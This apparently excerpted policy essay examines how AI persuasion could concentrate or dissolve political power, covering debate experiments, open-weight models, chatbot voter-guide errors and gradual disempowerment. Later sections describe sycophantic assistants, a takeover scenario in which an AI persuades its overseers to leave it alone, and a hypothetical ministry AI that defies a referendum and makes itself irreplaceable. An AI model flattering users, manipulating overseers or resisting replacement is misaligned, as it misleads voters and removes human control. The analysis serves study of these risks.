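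Prat's index shows what such a leader gains by closing rival outlets. Suppose assistants and broadcasters that favour the government have 30% of voters' attention, and 10% of voters are naive. The government's media power is then 0.03 / 0.97, or about 3%, which is enough to turn a 51.5–48.5 defeat into a tie. If it shuts down outlets with another 35% of attention, and voters divide that attention among the remaining outlets in proportion to their existing shares, the government's share of attention rises to 0.30 / 0.65, or 46%. Its media power then rises to about 5%, even if its AI doesn't improve. If a more persuasive assistant also raised the naive share from 10% to 30%, the government's media power would rise to 16%.

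In *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism*, Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley (2026) studied six countries with weakened democracies, including Hungary, India and Turkey. They found that political elites increasingly use generative AI for propaganda, but in different ways and to different degrees. Local politics and economics shape how these elites use it.

A leader in this position may not need to build anything. The government in Belmar's country already issues the company's licence, and it could use a security review of chatbots, introduced for good reasons, to demand changes to their political answers. At this stage, courts and newspapers could still object, and voters could remove the government. But whoever wins the next election will inherit any power over chatbots that the current government creates for itself.

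## No single controller: rival persuaders, open models and AI that nobody directs

Controlling one company's chatbot gives a government, or anyone else, much less influence if voters also hear equally good persuaders on the other side. This requires rivals to have their own AI and people to listen to more than one of them.

### Hearing both sides

The most relevant experiments test how people judge facts, not how they vote. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers and took questions. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right about half the time.

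The share of correct judgments rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two AIs and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one. Although the overall change with one AI was small, it changed many judgments in both directions. People who had started out right gave the right answer only 49% of the time after the AI argued for a wrong one, and people who had started out wrong switched to the right answer 75% of the time after the AI argued for it.

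People also changed their answers less often with two AIs (in 24–28% of sessions, depending on their views) than with one (35–38%). The two AIs seem to have partly cancelled each other's influence, and the influence that remained tended to favour the truth. A rival AI should therefore hinder a controller with a weak case more than one with a strong case.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) got a similar result on little-known scientific and technological subjects. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% when participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and didn't improve when only one copy argued. But on a related claim that hadn't been debated, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Rivals may therefore have to answer each other claim by claim.

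Both experiments made people read both sides and gave each side the same model. Gentzkow and Kamenica's theorem predicts that competition will inform an audience under conditions close to these. The questions also had correct answers, unlike the question of whether a port's jobs are worth a spoiled beach.

*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports that people who defended their own political views against an AI softened them. Their opinions became less polarised by 0.43 standard deviations, compared with people who wrote an essay without an AI partner. The AI had this effect even though each person was arguing the other side. Their opinions on three issues they hadn't discussed stayed the same.

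### Unequal rivals

AI makes persuasion cheaper for everyone, which can widen a richer campaign's lead over a poorer one. Suppose one campaign has $6 million and the other $3 million. If ordinary campaigning costs $100 per persuaded voter, they win over 60,000 and 30,000 people, a difference of 30,000. At $60 per voter, within the range researchers have estimated for AI, they win over 100,000 and 50,000, and the difference grows to 50,000. The richer campaign will run out of persuadable voters sooner, which limits its advantage.

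Access to data is also unequal. Hackenburg and colleagues needed records of tens of thousands of conversations to post-train models for persuasion. A small campaign would have to pay for such records, while a firm with a popular chatbot can collect them from its users.

Attention may be the most unequally divided of all. According to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44% of American adults use ChatGPT, 24% use Gemini, 8% use Grok and 6% use Claude. Suppose two suppliers with 44% and 8% of voters slant their chatbots in opposite directions, and each moves its own users by 2 percentage points. The larger supplier shifts the result by 0.44 × 2 = 0.88 points and the smaller one offsets 0.08 × 2 = 0.16, leaving a net shift of 0.72 points in the larger supplier's favor.

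Two campaigns that use the same model may not be equally persuasive either. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their own leanings, and that the second speaker had an advantage. The judges had been assigned personas, so the results may not carry over to voters. If they do, the pro-port side in the earlier referendum could have the better advocate even though nobody at Northlight chose a side.

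American parties already seem to favour different suppliers. *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* reports a survey of campaign professionals in which Democrats leaned towards Claude and Republicans towards ChatGPT, while Grok's users were almost all Republicans. Republicans also used AI to create content at about twice the rate of Democrats. A supplier in this position could help one party without slanting any arguments, by raising its price or limiting how many messages campaigns can send.

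### What open-weight models change

A campaign that uses an open-weight model doesn't depend on a supplier's permission or prices. Anyone with suitable computers can download the model, retrain it and keep using it even if its maker later withdraws it.

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI calculates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, which is similar to the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6–7 months for hacking and other cyber skills. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on tests whose questions are secret, so public tests may understate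 the lag.

None of these comparisons measures persuasion. The lag in persuasion could be shorter, because persuasiveness seems to depend more on post-training and instructions than on model size, or longer, if the leading firms have trained on private data about their users.

Open-weight models also make capture harder, because a government that pays suppliers to keep quiet can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. But most people will use a company's app rather than run a model themselves, and the government can pay or threaten that company instead. A government could also ban open-weight models. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

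Open-weight models still reflect their makers' choices. Kimi and GLM-5.3 come from Chinese companies that have to follow China's rules on political content at home. A campaign that downloaded one might get a model that avoids subjects the Chinese government dislikes. The campaign could retrain it, but would first have to notice the problem. Users can also remove a model's safeguards (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026), so open models help covert propagandists as well as small parties.

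Above all, an open-weight model doesn't come with an audience. It reduces inequality in skill much more than inequality in attention.

### Assistants that work for citizens

Page argues that citizens could also use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements, which today takes time and expertise. Politicians who expected such checks would have less reason to make dubious claims. He cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which using AI to research political questions improved their knowledge and their ability to tell true information from false. The gains were similar to those from an ordinary internet search, so the advantage of AI may be that more people would look things up.

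Page's other example is Rosie, a program that Brazilian activists launched in 2016 to look for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. Anyone could examine the results. They were much easier to check than a general political assistant's summary of a candidate's views, because Rosie had a narrow task and used official records.

American chatbots did badly at the fairly basic job of making voter guides in October 2026. For the *Washington Post* article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) requested more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the country. The chatbots didn't give the address's congressional district in 48% of cases, and when they did, they were wrong 22% of the time, so only about 41% of the guides (0.52 × 0.78) gave the right district. ChatGPT also invented a Senate race in Missouri.

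Random mistakes like these hurt voters without giving anyone power, but mistakes that favour one side may give that side power. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a NewsGuard audit in which 48.2% of chatbots' election answers cited partisan websites that look like local newspapers. Only one of the 168 answers identified such a site as partisan.

A citizen's assistant may also have to judge arguments from more capable AI systems. Carro and colleagues tested this by having weaker models judge the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. Someone with an older, free assistant might therefore get little protection against a campaign that can afford the best model.

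Page accepts that his hopeful scenario depends on assistants that serve their users, and on competition and transparency that keep AI companies from shaping the answers. His scenario therefore assumes that nobody already has much control over what people hear.

### Groups that admit only their own AI

Barnes describes almost the opposite outcome in *Risks from AI persuasion*. As AI becomes more persuasive, people grow afraid that a hostile AI will manipulate them or their children. They use only AI that shares their ideology, including as tutors for their children. Members of each group then hear fewer outside arguments, so they trust outsiders less and become even more careful about what they expose themselves to. At the extreme, groups are almost completely isolated from each other.

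The fear can be reasonable at every step. A filter that blocks manipulation is useful, and Barnes hopes people will have trustworthy ones. But if a filter also blocks good arguments from the other side, people lose the correction that helped participants in the experiments with two AIs.

Some of the conditions already exist. Barnes cites surveys from 2016 in which about 40% of Americans said they would be upset if their child married a supporter of the other party. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that Donald Trump often calls AI "woke", while prominent Democrats warn that it reproduces racial and gender biases. They found in an experiment that such suspicions make a chatbot less persuasive. A group's leaders could therefore protect their influence by telling members that every other AI is biased.

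An AI made for one side could also argue openly for that side. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* concludes that an AI company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that this would risk a backlash from customers. A company whose customers all want an AI with the same politics faces little risk of such a backlash.

Power can be concentrated without a single controller if voters are split into isolated groups, each with its own AI. Suppose a country has 20 million voters in ten equal groups, and each group votes as its AI's controller wants. Six controllers who agree can then decide any referendum. Without that influence, it would take more than 10 million voters.

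ChatGPT has more than five times as many American users as Grok, so most people still haven't chosen a chatbot for its politics.

### Influence without control of any chatbot

Someone with a website can influence several rival chatbots at once. Ben Torres Ezrick, who has held senior jobs at Google, Zoom and the video platform Rumble, used AI agents to profile thousands of American political candidates for a site called the Ballot Brief. He wanted both people and chatbots to read it.

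For *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, Duncan and Schaul (2026) and a data firm asked chatbots from six companies for a voter guide to every race, using an address in each of America's 3,100 counties. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. By Ezrick's own count, Microsoft's AI systems referred to the site more than 680,000 times in 30 days.

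Chatbots also regularly cited two similar sites. The founder of one, Smarter.Vote, hadn't planned for this and thinks chatbots cite his site because it lists its sources. Better alternatives weren't always available. Ballotpedia, an established site with about 90 staff, had been accidentally blocking ChatGPT because of faulty security settings. The pro-Russian sites aimed at chatbots were likewise most successful on subjects that better sources hadn't covered.

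Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, worries about Ezrick's politics because Ezrick was chief marketing officer at Rumble, which Werdmuller calls far-right. But the problems Duncan and Schaul list are mistakes that show no sign of a deliberate slant. For example, the site merged two candidates named Robert Garcia and credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that passed before he took office. Copilot repeated the claim about Husted.

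After the journalists showed OpenAI their results, the share of ChatGPT answers citing the Ezrick site fell to 4% in a second round of tests, but by then Claude had started to cite it frequently. Outsiders can affect what chatbots tell people, but a supplier that notices can quickly reduce that influence. The journalists counted citations for one detailed request, so their results don't show how often the site appears in answers to ordinary questions, or whether it changed anyone's vote.

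An AI compiled the claim about Husted, another AI repeated it, and no person decided that voters should hear it. Such cases may become common. Mowafak Allaham, a doctoral student at Northwestern University, found that AI had produced 16% of the sources that chatbots cited on politics, health and the environment.

### AI that serves nobody's plan

AI could also influence people's politics consistently without anyone intending it. Barnes gives the example of an assistant whose maker, wanting only satisfied customers, trains it on their feedback. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that support what they already think, so training makes such answers more common. Eventually the assistant offers people strong arguments for their own position and weak versions of other positions. Linch counts this flattery, usually called sycophancy, as persuasion, even though the AI isn't planning anything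 during the conversation.

Chatbots give different people different political answers. Timoneda showed this with invented users, and *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, found the same with real ones. Just before the midterms, 160 people asked ChatGPT the same election questions in their own accounts, with its memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. Neither study shows that training on approval caused these differences.

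Flattery could affect who rules even though it doesn't push everyone towards one party. Suppose a government fails badly and would normally lose a tenth of its supporters. If flattering AI assistants persuade half of those people to stay, it loses only a twentieth. Any party that was already ahead would benefit, even if it had no plan to use AI.

An AI might also have goals that its makers didn't intend and use persuasion to pursue them. Linch, writing about future systems, thinks superhuman persuasion would be a key ability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover. Such an AI could win the trust of the people who decide what it is allowed to do, or build public support for leaving it alone. It might need to convince only a few people, so evidence about electorates is little help in judging the danger.

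### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose power even if no AI seeks it. People have influence partly through their votes and purchases, but also because they are needed. In the United States, for example, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

Firms that replace workers with cheaper and better AI will outcompete those that don't. People then earn and spend less, so businesses have less reason to make what people want. Governments also depend less on taxing wages, as Hadshar warned. AI produces more of the art, news and companionship that shape people's values. It may also more efficiently serve existing bad incentives, such as a market's tendency to reward harmful products.

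The changes reinforce each other. Firms that profit from automation use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which leads to more automation. Persuasion is part of this process, and each firm might use it only to protect its own business.

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a situation in which people may stay rich, perhaps through government payments, but have less and less say over the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Making each AI do what its designers want wouldn't be enough to prevent either outcome, because such an AI still replaces workers whose cooperation used to matter.

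Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is also weakening what people would need to stop this, whether by taxing AI companies or by forbidding machines to make certain decisions. People might use the state to protect their jobs, but AI companies would by then have more influence over the state. Governments could also use AI to shape opinion, which would make it harder for citizens to organise.

This shows that resistance would be difficult, not that it would fail. Resistance should be easiest early on, while governments still need workers and taxpayers. The reply also depends on companies and states being able to persuade people to accept a loss of power, and there is only weak evidence that AI can do this in ordinary life. But little persuasion may be necessary if the loss is only relative. People whose incomes rise every year may see nothing to resist, and a country that does resist may fall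 behind those that don't.

### Power held by an AI and power lost by everyone

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that certain advanced AI systems already hold power. It treats them as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses, though not as conscious beings or legal persons. Its reason is that AI screens job applicants, decides on loans and selects what people read, with little human involvement. But a bank that can replace its lending software tomorrow still has the power over loans, even if its staff never look at individual decisions. The claim is more convincing where nobody can realistically overrule the system.

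Suppose voters in Belmar's country reject the port in a referendum, and the port is built anyway. If one AI runs the ministry, ignores the result and has made itself impossible to replace, power is concentrated in that AI. The same is true if the ministry uses a thousand copies of one model, all pursuing the same aim.

Now suppose that no AI system defies the vote to cancel the port. Banks, builders and insurers each use a different AI to protect their own profits, and together these systems make cancelling the port so expensive that no government can afford it. The voters have lost power, but nobody has gained it, because nobody chose this outcome or can reverse it alone.

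If Northlight's directors could have retrained the ministry's AI but did nothing because they liked the port, they hold the power, even if they say the AI acted by itself.

People would need a way to shut down or replace an AI that had taken over the ministry. But if many firms' systems had produced the result together, switching off any one system would change very little, so people would need rules that bind all the firms at once.
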